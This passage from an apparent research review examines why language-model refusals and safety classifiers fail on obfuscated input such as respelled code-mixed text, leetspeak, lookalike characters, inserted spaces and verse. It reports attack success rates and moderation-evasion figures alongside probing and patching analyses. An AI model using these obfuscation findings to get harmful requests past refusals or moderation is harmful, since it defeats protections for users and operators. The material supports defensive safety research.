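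Banerjee and colleagues then tested whether the most offensive words account for the failures. Mistral-7B gave harmful answers to 64% of questions fully mixed with Bengali, compared with about 20% of the unmixed questions. When the researchers translated only the most offensive word, the rate was 28%, and when they translated the two most offensive words, it was 18%. Translating these words reproduced little of the effect, even though they lost the most attribution in the failures. The test covered only translation, so it does not rule out a larger role for single words when someone misspells them.

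### What the hidden states contain

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states. For a hidden state h, it estimates the probability that the request is harmful as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + c)),

where training sets the weights w and the constant c. If the probe classifies new requests correctly, the hidden states contain the information in an easily readable form. The model itself may still make no use of it. A probe can also fail on a new kind of text for two quite different reasons: the information may be missing, or it may lie along a different direction from the one the probe learned.

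Aswal and Jaiswal trained a probe for each layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in plain English. Each probe's input was the average hidden state over all the tokens of a request. On English requests not seen in training, accuracy was about 0.99 in every layer. They applied the same probes, without retraining, to respelled requests in mixed Hindi and English. Accuracy was about 0.5, no better than guessing, for the initial token vectors. It rose to about 0.99 in layers 7 to 17 and fell back to about 0.5 in layers 24 to 32.

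The early rise fits other research on split words. Yang and colleagues showed that models rebuild words from single letters and need them early. Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied twelve models in *Inside the LLM Word Factory* and found that this rebuilding happens mostly in the first 6% to 30% of the layers, or by about layer 10 in a 32-layer model. So by the middle of the model, a respelled request looks enough like an English one for the same probe to work on both.

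Aswal and Jaiswal read the later fall as the point where safety training stops carrying over to respelled text. But the probe test has no version that mixes the languages and keeps the normal spelling, so the fall could be due to the Hindi rather than the respelling. The last layers prepare predictions of the next word, which is seldom the same in a mostly Hindi sentence as in an English one, so hidden states would differ between the two languages whether or not the request was harmful. A probe trained on late hidden states from respelled text could show whether the information about harm was lost or only encoded differently.

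Even the probes' high accuracies may partly reflect differences in subject or style, not just harmfulness. People wrote the harmful respelled requests by hand, while an AI model produced the harmless ones by converting instructions from a general collection.

### Training the later layers to treat both spellings alike

Because a probe cannot show what causes a refusal, Aswal and Jaiswal also changed the model. They kept the layers up to 17 fixed and trained layers 18 to 32 on pairs of requests, one in plain English and one respelled in mixed text. Training minimised a loss with two parts:

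L = α L_align + β L_distill.

The first part, L_align, makes the hidden states of the two versions similar. For each trained layer, it calculates 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the average hidden state of the English request and that of the respelled one. L_align is the mean of these values over the trained layers, and is zero when the two averages point in the same direction at every layer.

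The second part makes the outputs similar. It compares the probabilities that the original model gives to each next token after the English request, p_T, with those that the model in training gives after the respelled one, p_S:

L_distill = τ² Σ p_T log(p_T / p_S).

The sum runs over the vocabulary and is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. Suppose only two first words are possible, and the model gives *I* a probability of 0.9 and *Sure* 0.1 after the English request, but 0.2 and 0.8 after the respelled one. The sum is then 0.9 × log(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. The constant τ, set to 2, evens out the probabilities so that unlikely words also count. Both α and β were 1.

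The researchers then tested the model on 521 harmful requests that another model had converted into respelled mixed text. They also trained versions of the model with only one part of the loss. The last column of the table gives the share of non-refusal replies that were relevant to the original request.

| Training | Harmful answers | Relevant replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 94% |
| Similar hidden states only | 40% | 42% |
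| Similar outputs only | 19% | 86% |
| Both | 22% | 91% |

With the full loss, harmful answers fell by about half and the model still understood most requests. In the late layers, the accuracy of English probes on respelled text rose from about 0.5 to between 0.9 and 0.99.

Making the hidden states similar raised probe accuracy in much the same way but barely reduced harmful answers, and it made many replies irrelevant. Good probe accuracy in the late layers therefore does not ensure refusal. The reduction in harmful answers came from matching the outputs. This training used no refusal labels, but it in effect taught the model to refuse respelled requests by copying the original model's outputs. Those outputs would have been mostly refusals, since the original model gave harmful answers to only 6% of the plain English requests in the main test.

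The experiment shows that the later layers, once trained, can produce more refusals from the hidden states they already receive. The tokeniser and the fixed layers processed the respelled words exactly as before, so enough information about the harm must have survived to layer 17. This does not show that the failure starts after that layer, because training the later layers might compensate for an earlier problem. The experiment did not include a comparison that trained only the early layers.

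The training results also leave open how much of the failure is due to the tokeniser. The way it splits altered text may still cause a model without this training to fail, even if training can compensate for it. To separate the effect of the splitting from the effects of unfamiliar language and spelling, researchers would have to repeat the training with text that differs from plain English in only one of these ways. The results also do not include refusals of harmless requests, so some of the improvement may come from the model refusing more requests of every kind.

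### Copying hidden states from one run to another

Activation patching tests cause and effect more directly. A researcher runs a model on two inputs, copies some of the internal activations from one run into the other, and lets the second run finish. If the output changes, the copied activations must contain something that affects it.

Busigin and Pinter used the method on harmless split words. Llama 2 7B rebuilds *poor* well from po + or, but rebuilds *error* badly from err + or. The researchers took what attention had brought to *or* in an early layer during the run for *poor*, and copied it into the run for *error*. The hidden state near the end of the model then resembled the one for *poor*. Over 6,409 such pairs, the copy closed 53% of the distance between the failed run and the successful one. In a comparable test with ordinary word pairs that need no rebuilding, such as *the cat* and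 *a cat*, it closed only 6%. Attention in that layer evidently passes on the information that the model needs to join the pieces.

For refusal, researchers can copy a hidden state from the plain request into the run for the altered one and measure how far the refusal gap recovers:

restoration = (patched gap − altered gap) / (plain gap − altered gap).

If the gap is +9 for the plain request, −2 for the altered one and +3.5 after patching, then patching has restored 5.5 of the 11 points lost, or 50%. High restoration at layer 20 does not mean that layer 20 produced the signal, because a hidden state contains the results of all earlier layers.

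Li and colleagues combined patching with a calculation of each layer's contribution to the gap. Because layers add their updates together, the gap is roughly a sum:

gap ≈ Σ uₗ · (w_refuse − w_comply),

where uₗ is the update from layer l at the final position, and the two w vectors are the ones the model uses to score the likeliest refusing and complying words. The sum accounted for 65% to 87% of the gap. In Qwen-3-4B, most layers pushed towards compliance, and a few late ones outweighed them. The very last layer alone contributed +53 points.

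The table compares the range of layers that pushed towards refusal with the layer where patching had the most effect. Each patching figure appears to be the extra restoration gained by copying the hidden state at that layer instead of at the previous layer.

| Model | Number of layers | Layers pushing towards refusal | Largest gain from patching (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 36 | 28–35 | Layer 19: 38% ± 21 |
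| Qwen-2.5-7B | 28 | 22–26 | Layer 19: 30% ± 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 24–30 | Layer 34: over 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 20–31 | Layer 14: 23% ± 18 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 22–31 | Layer 9: 20% ± 18 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the refusal signal lies in roughly the last 30% of the layers and that splitting words disrupts it there. The calculation supports the first claim, though the 30% boundary is approximate. A separate list in the same paper starts at layer 16 for Llama and Mistral, halfway through the model, and includes layers 15 and 16 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

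The calculation is also likely to favour late layers, because it counts only direct changes to the scores of a few opening words. An earlier layer might identify a request as harmful without affecting those scores until a later layer responds. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) gives an example of a late layer affecting wording. Removing a set of refusal-related features at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B changed refusals such as "I cannot provide instructions" into warnings that the request was dangerous. A reply that opens with *This* instead of *I* can lower the refusal gap even though the model still isn't helping.

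The patching results fit the second half of the conclusion less well. In four of the five models, patching gave the largest gain before the layers that pushed towards refusal. This suggests that the damage starts earlier, so the late layers receive a weaker input. But the test used only 20 requests per model, and the interval for Mistral runs from 2% to 38%, so the exact layer numbers are little better than rough guesses.

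The patching results are also hard to reconcile with the procedure Li and colleagues describe, in which they copied the hidden state at the final position. Copying it after the last layer should restore the whole gap, because the scores depend on nothing else. Copying it in the first few layers should restore very little, because that position holds the same marker token in both runs. In a follow-up test with up to ten requests per model, they report the opposite pattern, with restoration averaging 83% to 105% in layers 1 to 12 and only 4% to 21% in layers 25 to 28.

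In Llama, restoration falls from 103% in layers 9 to 12 to 17% in layers 17 to 20. This pattern would make sense if the experiment copied the hidden states of the request's own words, which stop mattering once attention has carried their content to the final position. It would also make sense if the experiment copied states from the altered run into the plain one. Either way, the important change would come in the middle of the model. The published description does not settle which explanation is right, so the patching is weak evidence for any particular location.

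Li and colleagues also measured late-layer attention from the final position to the sensitive words. Splitting reduced this attention by 11% to 29% in the two Qwen models and Gemma, but increased it by 9% in Llama and 18% in Mistral. The refusal gap collapsed in all five models, so a loss of attention to the sensitive words cannot be the general explanation. This is another reason for caution about the attribution results.

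Li and colleagues divide the models into two groups. In Qwen and Gemma, copying a single layer's state closed a fair amount of the gap, while in Llama and Mistral the effect was spread over many layers. They say Llama and Mistral both have SentencePiece tokenisers, which would suggest that the type of tokeniser affects how the damage spreads. That label is doubtful for Llama 3.1, whose tokeniser builds every token from bytes, as OpenAI's do. They also say that five models are too few to separate the effect of the tokeniser from that of training.

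## Is the tokeniser the cause, or is it the training data?

When Aswal and Jaiswal retrained the later layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, harmful answers to respelled requests fell by about half, although the tokeniser still split the words the same way. That suggests the fault lies in training. But even before the retraining, the model refused most such requests in plain English, where the tokeniser leaves common words whole, so the splitting may expose the fault. Researchers disagree about which to call the cause. The answer matters to developers because they can change the refusal training of an existing model, but usually have to train a new model to change the tokeniser.

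### Three accounts

Aswal and Jaiswal call tokenisation the root cause. In their account, a misspelling breaks a sensitive word into harmless-looking pieces that add little to the score for a refusal, so the model answers even though it understands the request. They also say that pre-training includes the informal spellings people use in text messages, while refusal training typically uses standard ones.

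Suppose a tokeniser had a single token for a respelled word, such as *dezain* for *design*. If the root cause is that tokenisers split respelled words, this should prevent the failure. But if the cause is a gap in the training data, the model may still fail, because refusal training never included that token.

Li and colleagues combine the two claims. They argue that splitting turns familiar words into unfamiliar tokens, which the model can understand from pre-training. But it never learned to refuse requests that contain them, because refusal training includes only clean text. They apply this explanation only to changes in spelling and spacing. Before examining their retraining results, they specified findings that would count against it, such as an alteration that leaves words whole but lowers the refusal gap as much as splitting them does.

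*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) studied models of that time, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, and proposed two broader reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives, where training to follow instructions conflicts with training to refuse. The second is mismatched generalisation, where a model gains abilities that safety training does not reach, because pre-training uses a larger and more varied body of text. The model can then follow a request in an unusual form without applying what it learned about refusing. Wei and colleagues named leetspeak as one case among many, several of which involve no unusual spelling. They had no access to the companies' training data, so they called it only "likely" that safety training lacked such inputs.

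Later studies describe the same pattern. *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize* (Long, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety fine-tuning on one form of text did not carry over even to slight variations of that form. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports that refusal learned in text does not always carry over to robot control, although it tested only one wording per task, with few trials per condition.

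Mismatched generalisation is hard to refute because it describes a pattern more than a mechanism. Whenever a model refuses a plain request but understands and answers an altered version, one can say that refusal generalised less widely than understanding. The idea becomes testable when it predicts something the other accounts do not, such as a failure on text whose words the tokeniser does not split.

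### Changing tokens, characters and style separately

An experimenter can move the token boundaries without changing the text, add characters without splitting the words, or change the style while keeping ordinary tokens. The table shows how each change should affect refusal under each explanation, assuming the model still understands the request.

| Change | Splitting is the root cause | Refusal training lacks split words | Refusal generalises less widely than ability |
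|---|---|---|---|
| Same text, new token boundaries | Weaker | Weaker | Probably weaker |
| New characters, words left whole | No change | Little change | Possibly weaker |
| Ordinary tokens, unusual style | No change | No prediction | Possibly weaker |

Geh and colleagues found that refusal weakened in three small models when the token boundaries changed but the text stayed the same. All three accounts predict this, so the result does not help to choose between them. If refusal had not changed, that would have counted against both the root-cause account and the coverage account.

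How much new token boundaries harm a model's performance also depends on training. Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned models on text split in several ways. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Afterwards the models lost less accuracy when the token boundaries moved. Fine-tuning on English alone also helped in other languages, and sampling systematically from a diverse range of splits worked best overall. They measured accuracy, not refusal, but their results show that training can make a model less dependent on one way of splitting text.

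In a control test, Li and colleagues added new characters that left words whole and found less than half the effect of splitting them. Under a strict version of the root-cause account, there would be no effect at all. However, both averages count the size of each change and ignore its direction, so part of each may be fluctuation that any edit would cause. Replacing a letter in a neutral word usually left the gap almost unchanged, which suggests that fluctuation is not the whole explanation. The result fits the coverage account best, but it comes from a single model.

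Banerjee and colleagues found that three open models gave harmful answers more often when questions mixed English with another language in normal spelling. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that refusal weakened in every model family tested when requests were in verse. Refusal can therefore fail on text in an unusual style even when the tokeniser does not split a sensitive word.

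Neither finding completely isolates the effect of style. Tokenisers often break Hindi or Bengali words written in Latin letters into several short pieces, so mixed text is more fragmented than plain English even if its sensitive English words stay whole. Verse mostly uses ordinary words, but Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) observe in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* that rewriting a request as verse also replaces many of its explicit terms. This change of vocabulary may account for some of the effect.

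Sorokoletova and colleagues also tested whether the model, Qwen3-14B, fails to recognise verse. They trained simple classifiers on summaries of the model's attention patterns. The classifiers could tell verse from prose almost perfectly, but within either format they were much worse at predicting whether the reply would be harmful. The model evidently processes verse differently from prose, but that difference alone does not determine whether it refuses.

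Failures that look alike may also have different causes. *Minionese* found that translating text, changing its script and mixing languages weaken refusal in different ways inside the model. Fragmentation could therefore matter a lot for misspelled words and very little for verse.

### What public refusal training data contain

The coverage account depends on the claim that refusal training contains no fragmented text. To check this, Li and colleagues scanned 30,000 examples from three public safety datasets (PKU-SafeRLHF, BeaverTails and Anthropic's HH-RLHF). They looked for leetspeak, spaces inserted into words, and capital letters scattered within words, and found no deliberately fragmented prompts.

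Such a result depends on how well the scanner works, so Li and colleagues tested its recall, the share of altered prompts that it detects. On 270 prompts that they had altered themselves, it detected all of those in leetspeak, 99% of those with scattered capitals and 61% of those with inserted spaces. For spaces, recall was 30% with three per prompt, 53% with six and 100% with ten. They argue that the missed cases matter little, because light spacing does not reliably turn the gap negative. In one of their examples, though, fewer than ten spaces did turn it negative.

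The recall figures give a rough upper limit on how common such prompts could be. If a share q of prompts contains a given alteration and the scanner detects a share ρ of those, the chance that it finds none in n randomly chosen prompts is

(1 − ρq)ⁿ.

This chance falls to 5% when q is about 3/(ρn). For leetspeak, with ρ = 1 and n = 30,000, q is then one prompt in 10,000. For inserted spaces, q is about one in 6,000 at the overall recall of 61%, and one in 3,000 for the lightest spacing. Deliberate alterations of these kinds are evidently rare in the three datasets, though they may not be absent.

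The count of zero probably involved some human judgement, and presumably means that no alterations looked deliberate. The scanner's published rule for leetspeak would also flag ordinary words such as *19th*, and 30,000 prompts almost certainly contain some of those. In a separate check of 500 prompts, the scanner's only false alarm was an acronym.

The scanner had no rule for reversed words, upside-down letters, lookalike characters, invisible characters or typing errors, so the scan does not show whether the datasets contain them. Typing errors also split words into fragments, and large collections of typed messages normally contain some, so the claim that refusal training uses only clean text is probably too strong. Refusal training may include some words fragmented by accident but very few requests fragmented on purpose.

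A more serious limit is that the developers of the tested models keep their safety data private. They may have added altered requests to it, especially since researchers had described the problem by 2023. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the public datasets are only a stand-in for this data. Even if the private data had the same gap, that alone would not show that the gap causes the failures.

### Where the refusal gap comes from

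Li and colleagues also considered whether pre-training was at fault. Rare tokens might have weaker links to everything a model has learned, which might suppress refusal regardless of later training. To test this, they measured the refusal gap in three base models and their finished versions, using 50 harmful requests. The table gives the average gap, with the number of requests with a positive gap in brackets.

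| Model | Base model, plain format | Base model, chat format | Finished model, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +1.6 (41) | −0.3 (17) | +13.6 (49) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.8 (46) | +1.8 (50) | +15.7 (49) |
| Mistral-7B | +2.6 (49) | +2.6 (50) | +9.0 (50) |

A base model has not been trained to reply to prompts in the chat format, so Li and colleagues consider the plain format the fairer test.

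They describe the increase from base to finished model as 3.5-fold to 9-fold. Because the scores are logarithmic, the difference in points is more informative than the ratio. The gap grew by 6.4 points in Mistral, 12.0 in Qwen and 13.9 in Llama. These increases multiply the odds of a refusing word over a complying one by about 600 in Mistral and about a million in Llama.

Even the small positive gaps in the base models may have little to do with refusal, because *I* counts as a refusing word and many kinds of text begin with it. Therefore, nearly all of the refusal signal in the finished models probably comes from later training.

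The comparison rules out pre-training alone as the source of the strong refusal signal that splitting later weakens, but weak links between rare tokens and their meanings could still contribute to the weakening. Refusal training builds on the pre-trained model's representation of a word. If the model represents the fragments of a harmful word less clearly than the whole word, the fragments may trigger refusal less strongly, even though refusal training created the entire gap.

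The measurements cannot settle this because they cover only unaltered requests. Repeating them with split words would not help much, since the gap in a base model is already so small that splitting could barely reduce it. A better test would measure how clearly the base model's hidden states represent each harmful word, both whole and split. If the words that lose the most clarity when split are also the ones whose splitting most weakens refusal in the finished model, pre-training is part of the explanation.

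### Why does helpfulness carry over better than refusal?

Li and colleagues say that pre-training teaches a model to understand messy text. But Zheng and colleagues found that most of the ability to reply fluently to such text appears only during supervised fine-tuning, which also uses standard tokenisation.

Fine-tuning teaches a model to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones, using examples almost entirely in standard tokens. Fluent answering carries over to split text fairly well, but refusal apparently does so less well. This is a problem for the coverage account, because the lack of split examples is common to both skills and so cannot by itself explain the difference.

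One possible reason is that the model can learn to reply in clean prose as a general habit, since nearly every request calls for it, whereas only some requests should be refused and the model has to identify the harm in them first. A slightly altered word may leave enough information for a relevant answer but not enough to lead to a refusal.

Some indirect evidence suggests that safe behaviour is harder to generalise than unsafe behaviour. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) trained models to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher, in quadcopter navigation and in customer-management tasks for a language model. The two teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but models that learned from the safe teacher had considerably more trouble on new ones. Neither setting involved altered spelling. If refusal is similarly hard to generalise,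 some failures on altered text would occur with any tokeniser.

### Necessary, sufficient and contributing causes

Part of the disagreement comes from the word *cause*. A necessary cause must be present for the failure to happen. A sufficient cause always produces the failure. A contributing cause makes the failure more likely in combination with other conditions, but need not be necessary or sufficient.

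The experiment with unchanged text shows that fragmentation can contribute to guardrail failure. But guardrails can also fail without it, as language mixing and verse show, and it is not always enough to make them fail. In Maddula's study, GPT-OSS 20B could read the leetspeak and still refused nearly all of the requests.

Li and colleagues conclude that the missing training examples are necessary but not sufficient to explain the failure. There is good evidence that they are not sufficient. Models refuse many altered requests that their refusal training probably did not include, and adding altered examples has not reliably repaired refusal without also making models refuse harmless requests. The evidence does not show that the gap in the data is necessary. Researchers would need a model whose refusal training clearly covers an alteration and which then never fails on it.

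If split words cause failures only when the model's training didn't cover them, the failures can't be meaningfully divided between the tokeniser and the training data. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5% of requests when the words are whole, and to 45% when the tokeniser splits them. Training the model on split words would bring the rate back down to 5%, and so would a tokeniser that kept the words whole. Each fix removes the full increase of 40 percentage points, so crediting each cause with 40 points would count the same increase twice.

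In that case, calling the training data the root cause would be just as accurate as calling the tokeniser the root cause. Aswal and Jaiswal's retraining result is consistent with this, because they halved the failures without changing the tokeniser, which they call the root cause. Their term would be justified only if splitting weakened refusal whatever the refusal training contained.

### An experiment that would separate the accounts

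Comparing existing models cannot separate the effect of the tokeniser from that of the training data, because models from different companies differ in both. Altıntaş and colleagues avoided this problem by training fourteen small models that differ only in their tokenisers. The models have the same design and the same mixture of training text, and tokens that appeared in several vocabularies started with the same vectors.

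The researchers then tested the models on about 5,000 questions in five languages, including versions with typing errors, lookalike characters, unusual formatting and other changes. The average share of accuracy lost ranged from 17% with TokenMonster to 27% with Tekken, a tokeniser from the French company Mistral. The choice of tokeniser therefore affects how well a model handles altered text, but even the best of the fourteen lost 17%, so much of the difficulty was common to all.

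The model with ByT5's tokeniser receives every text as single bytes, so altering a word may change its bytes but cannot break it into smaller pieces than usual. If fragmentation were the main reason models misread altered text, this model should have done far better than the others.

| Kind of change | Accuracy lost with ByT5 | Average of all fourteen |
|---|---|---|
| English spelling and grammar errors | 4% | 11% |
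| English noise (typing errors, lookalikes, spacing) | 14% | 15% |
| Unicode styling | 53% | 53% |
| All categories | 22% | 24% |

It had a clear advantage with spelling and grammar errors, but almost none with noise or Unicode styling. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because each model trained on the same number of tokens and byte tokens cover less text. The model with ByT5's tokeniser saw about 100 gigabytes of text, compared with 471 for the model with Gemma 2's. Altıntaş and colleagues also trained four models on equal amounts of text, and found that the amount of text did not explain the differences in robustness.

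Byte-level input helped more in *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026), which compared models with 7 billion parameters on programming tasks. The model with an ordinary tokeniser solved 32.9% of the tasks at the first attempt, but 14.9% under a measure of robustness to altered prompts. The byte-level model solved fewer at the first attempt (26.2%) but more under the robustness measure (18.7%). The largest difference came from changes to spacing and indentation. How much a tokeniser matters therefore seems to vary with the task and the kind of alteration.

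Neither experiment measured refusal. The fourteen models are base models that answer multiple-choice questions, and Altıntaş and colleagues leave instruction-following to future work. To test whether the tokeniser or the training data is the cause, researchers could take two base models that are identical except that one has an ordinary tokeniser and the other reads bytes. They could give one copy of each model refusal training with plain requests only, and another copy the same training with some kinds of altered text added.

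The four resulting models would be tested on the same harmful requests in plain text, in the altered forms used in training, in altered forms left out of training, and in an unusual style with standard spelling. Harmless questions in each form would show whether a model could read the text and whether it refused too often.

If splitting is the root cause, the byte-level model should refuse altered requests nearly as often as plain ones, even after training on plain requests alone. If the cause is the lack of altered text in refusal training, adding it should restore refusal in the model with the ordinary tokeniser, including for new alterations that produce similar fragments. If refusal generalises less widely than ability, both models should fail to refuse alterations left out of training, and the added examples should help mainly with the alterations they include. Long and colleagues found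 that safety fine-tuning did not carry over to slight variations, which points towards this last outcome, but they did not vary the tokeniser.

The models would also have to be large enough to understand the altered requests, because a model with a billion parameters might fail on many requests that a larger one would understand and answer. Two models the size of those in *Proxy Compression* would be a better starting point, though both would first need the same instruction tuning.

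## Do separate safety classifiers fail for the same reason?

A safety classifier can fail just by misreading altered text, because it will often label a request it cannot read as safe and let it through. A language model that cannot read the request usually gives a confused or harmless reply.

In a service that has both, a harmful answer requires the classifier to miss the request, and the model to understand it and not refuse. The share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer is

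h = m × u × a,

where m is the share that the classifier misses, u is the share of those that the model understands, and a is the share of the understood ones that it answers. Suppose the classifier misses 10% of plain requests, and the model understands all of these and answers 5%, so h is 0.5%. If an alteration raises m to 80% and lowers u to 90%, h rises to 3.6%. Tested without the classifier, the same model would seem slightly safer with altered text, because its rate of harmful answers would fall from 5% to 4.5%.

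Many classifiers are much smaller than the models they protect because they have to check every request with little compute. *Baszta*, a Polish classifier from 2026, has 124 million parameters, about one sixty-fifth as many as Llama-3.1-8B. Within a model family, smaller models are generally worse at reading fragmented text. A classifier may also have a different tokeniser, although some, such as Meta's Llama Guard, are language models themselves and can share a tokeniser with the model they protect.

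### When a classifier loses a whole word

Suppose a classifier's WordPiece vocabulary contains *a*, *glass*, *of*, *water* and every Latin letter but no Cyrillic ones. Someone writes *a glass of water* with a Cyrillic *а* in the last word. WordPiece replaces the whole word with an "unknown" token, so the classifier receives *a*, *glass*, *of* and "unknown". The word *paper* with the same substitution would produce the same token, so the classifier could tell the two words apart only from their context.

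With the toy byte-level tokeniser, a model still receives w, 208, 176 and ter, so it has four of the five original letters and a good chance of working out the fifth.

Unknown tokens can explain only some failures. If the vocabulary includes the Cyrillic letter, WordPiece splits the word into pieces instead of replacing it with an unknown token. Leetspeak, reversed words and words with added spaces consist of ordinary characters, so WordPiece normally splits them too.

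Classifiers can also fail without any unknown tokens. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) tested a classifier that detects AI-written text, a different task from safety but one that uses a similar kind of model. Lookalike characters hid 41% of the machine-written samples from the classifier, but only 2% stayed hidden after the characters were converted back to Latin letters. Creanga and Dinu suggest that the lookalikes had turned common tokens into rare or unknown ones. The classifier was a RoBERTa model with a byte-level tokeniser, so rare tokens are the likelier explanation.

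### A commercial moderation service

Aswal and Jaiswal also ran their harmful requests through OpenAI's moderation service, which labels text for developers. It flagged about 61% of the English versions but only 7.39% of the versions that mixed Hindi with English and respelled key words. Yet GPT-4o-mini, also made by OpenAI, seldom misinterpreted the altered requests.

The drop cannot be attributed to the tokeniser, because the language and the spelling changed together. The service may be worse at judging Hindi in Latin letters, however it is spelled. Mixing the languages alone weakened refusal in language models, so it could plausibly affect a classifier too. Aswal and Jaiswal give no moderation figure for mixed-language text in normal spelling, which would have separated the two effects. The service also missed about 39% of the English requests, where neither explanation applies.

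### Which altered words do classifiers miss?

Researchers can examine a classifier more closely when they have its weights. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, describe a classifier with a separate output for each of five categories: hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. They tested the hate output on HateCheck-PL, a set of 3,815 short Polish sentences. Each group of sentences tests one thing, such as whether a classifier recognises hate when there are extra spaces inside words.

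Each group's score is accuracy, the share of its sentences that the classifier labels correctly. The hate output scored 0.41 on the group with added spaces. Every sentence in that group is hateful, so the output missed 59% of them, though another of the five outputs may have flagged some of these. Its accuracy over all the hateful sentences in the test was 0.54.

Górski and colleagues say that the remaining failures come from added spaces, lookalike characters and leetspeak, which they believe defeat the tokeniser. Their results don't fully support this, and show that altered spelling is one weakness among several. Their list of the worst groups includes the one with added spaces but none for lookalikes or leetspeak. The hate output scored even lower on hate expressed only through a slur (0.30) and on implicit hate (0.37), both in ordinary spelling.

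A second test suggests that training matters as well. The researchers altered 520 harmful prompts and counted how many of the classifier's labels changed, before adding a step that cleans up the text. The classifier had been trained on lookalikes, leetspeak and missing Polish accents, which changed between 2.6% and 7.1% of the labels. It had not been trained on added spaces, which changed 10.0%, or repeated letters, which changed 14.6%. The tokeniser was the same throughout, but the comparison is suggestive at best because the alterations also differed in how much of the text they changed.

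Classifiers may be sensitive to spelling partly because they can detect much harmful text by recognising words. Górski and colleagues compared their neural classifier with a simple statistical model that only counts words and short strings of letters. On text similar to the training data, the simple model had an average F1 of 0.87 over the five categories, and the neural classifier had 0.91. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of harmful texts a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A classifier that has learned mainly to recognise words typical of harmful text loses much of its evidence when their spelling changes.

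A classifier can give harmful text much lower scores than usual and still rank most of it above other text. An earlier version of the classifier gave self-harm texts an average probability of 0.81 on familiar data, but only 0.27 on the 520 prompts, which had normal spelling but an unfamiliar style. It still ranked a random self-harm prompt above a random other prompt 94% of the time, but many self-harm prompts would have fallen below a fixed cut-off such as 0.5. Altered spelling could have the same effect, much as it can shrink a language model's refusal gap without removing every sign of harm.

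### What the Korean results say about token boundaries

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) present KOTOX, a set of altered Korean sentences, in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*. They began with 2,294 pairs, each containing a toxic sentence and a neutral one. They made three altered versions of each pair, applying two, three or four of 17 rules based on how people disguise words online. They then trained HateBERT, an English classifier, on part of the altered set and tested it on another part.

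For each kind of change, the error ratio is the share of altered test texts that the classifier labelled wrongly, including neutral sentences it called toxic.

| Kind of change | Comparable change in English | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling by sound | *krazy kat* for *crazy cat* | 0.27 |
| Similar-looking characters | *w4ter* for *water* | 0.29 |
| Other scripts or languages | *see you mañana* for *see you tomorrow* | 0.29 |
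| Spacing and order of syllables | *wa ter* for *water* | 0.35 |
| Inserted symbols or emoji | decorations around words | 0.36 |

Lee and colleagues say the error ratio is high for changes to spacing and syllable order because these changes disrupt token boundaries. The rest of the table fits that explanation less well. A Korean character represents a whole syllable, so changing one sound in it replaces the character and usually the token. Yet spelling by sound had the lowest error ratio. Inserting symbols had the highest, even though the rule for inserting them avoids breaking up syllables and units of meaning and so should leave most tokens intact. Disrupted boundaries may contribute to the errors, but they do not predict which changes cause the most.

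Differences in the number of training examples may explain part of the order. Eight of the 17 rules concern sound, and these were the most common in the data, so the classifier saw many more examples of them in training. Each text also contains at least two changes, so a single error can count towards several rows of the table, which makes the ratios more alike than they would be with one change per text.

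The classifier also made many errors on unaltered text, where its F1 was 0.77. With equal numbers of toxic and neutral sentences, that suggests it mislabelled around 23% of them, so the alterations added perhaps 4 to 13 percentage points. Lee and colleagues publish no margins of error. If all 17 rules were equally common, about 240 test texts would contain inserted symbols, and the 95% margin on 0.36 would be about 0.06 either way. The difference between 0.35 and 0.36 is therefore too small to be meaningful, but the difference between 0.27 and 0.36 is probably real.

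A classifier and a language model can do poorly on different changes. In another part of the study, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to restore altered sentences and scored the results from 0 to 100 by how many short strings of characters they shared with the originals. Sentences with altered spacing scored 48.9, among the highest for any rule, and the model removed inserted symbols almost perfectly. Yet the classifier made the most errors on the two categories that include these changes. A language model may therefore easily read text that a classifier has mislabelled.

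### Does the type of tokeniser matter?

Schulz, Yeung and Evans (2025) report in *TokenBreak* that small spelling changes misled classifiers with BPE and WordPiece tokenisers but not those with Unigram tokenisers. The tokeniser may not be the reason, because developers usually build classifiers on ready-made models, and each model family comes with its own tokeniser. RoBERTa uses BPE, BERT and DistilBERT use WordPiece, and DeBERTa-v2 and XLM-RoBERTa use Unigram. These families also differ in their pre-training text and methods, which could also explain the result.

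The choice of model family can make a large difference even on unaltered text. When Górski and colleagues trained three models on the same data with the same settings, their average F1 scores on the 520 harmful prompts were 0.60 for HerBERT (a Polish model), 0.28 for a Polish RoBERTa and 0.16 for XLM-RoBERTa. XLM-RoBERTa has a Unigram tokeniser, so that type of tokeniser does not guarantee a good classifier.

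Unigram doesn't protect against every kind of alteration either. Lee and colleagues trained two classifiers based on XLM-RoBERTa, which uses Unigram, on unaltered Korean. One had an F1 of 0.92 on unaltered text and 0.70 on altered text. The other fell from 0.95 to 0.54, although its results varied widely between training runs. When they trained the classifiers on altered text instead, F1 on altered text rose to 0.85 and 0.90, with no loss on unaltered text and no change of tokeniser. Much of the weakness seems to depend on the training data, as with refusal in language models.

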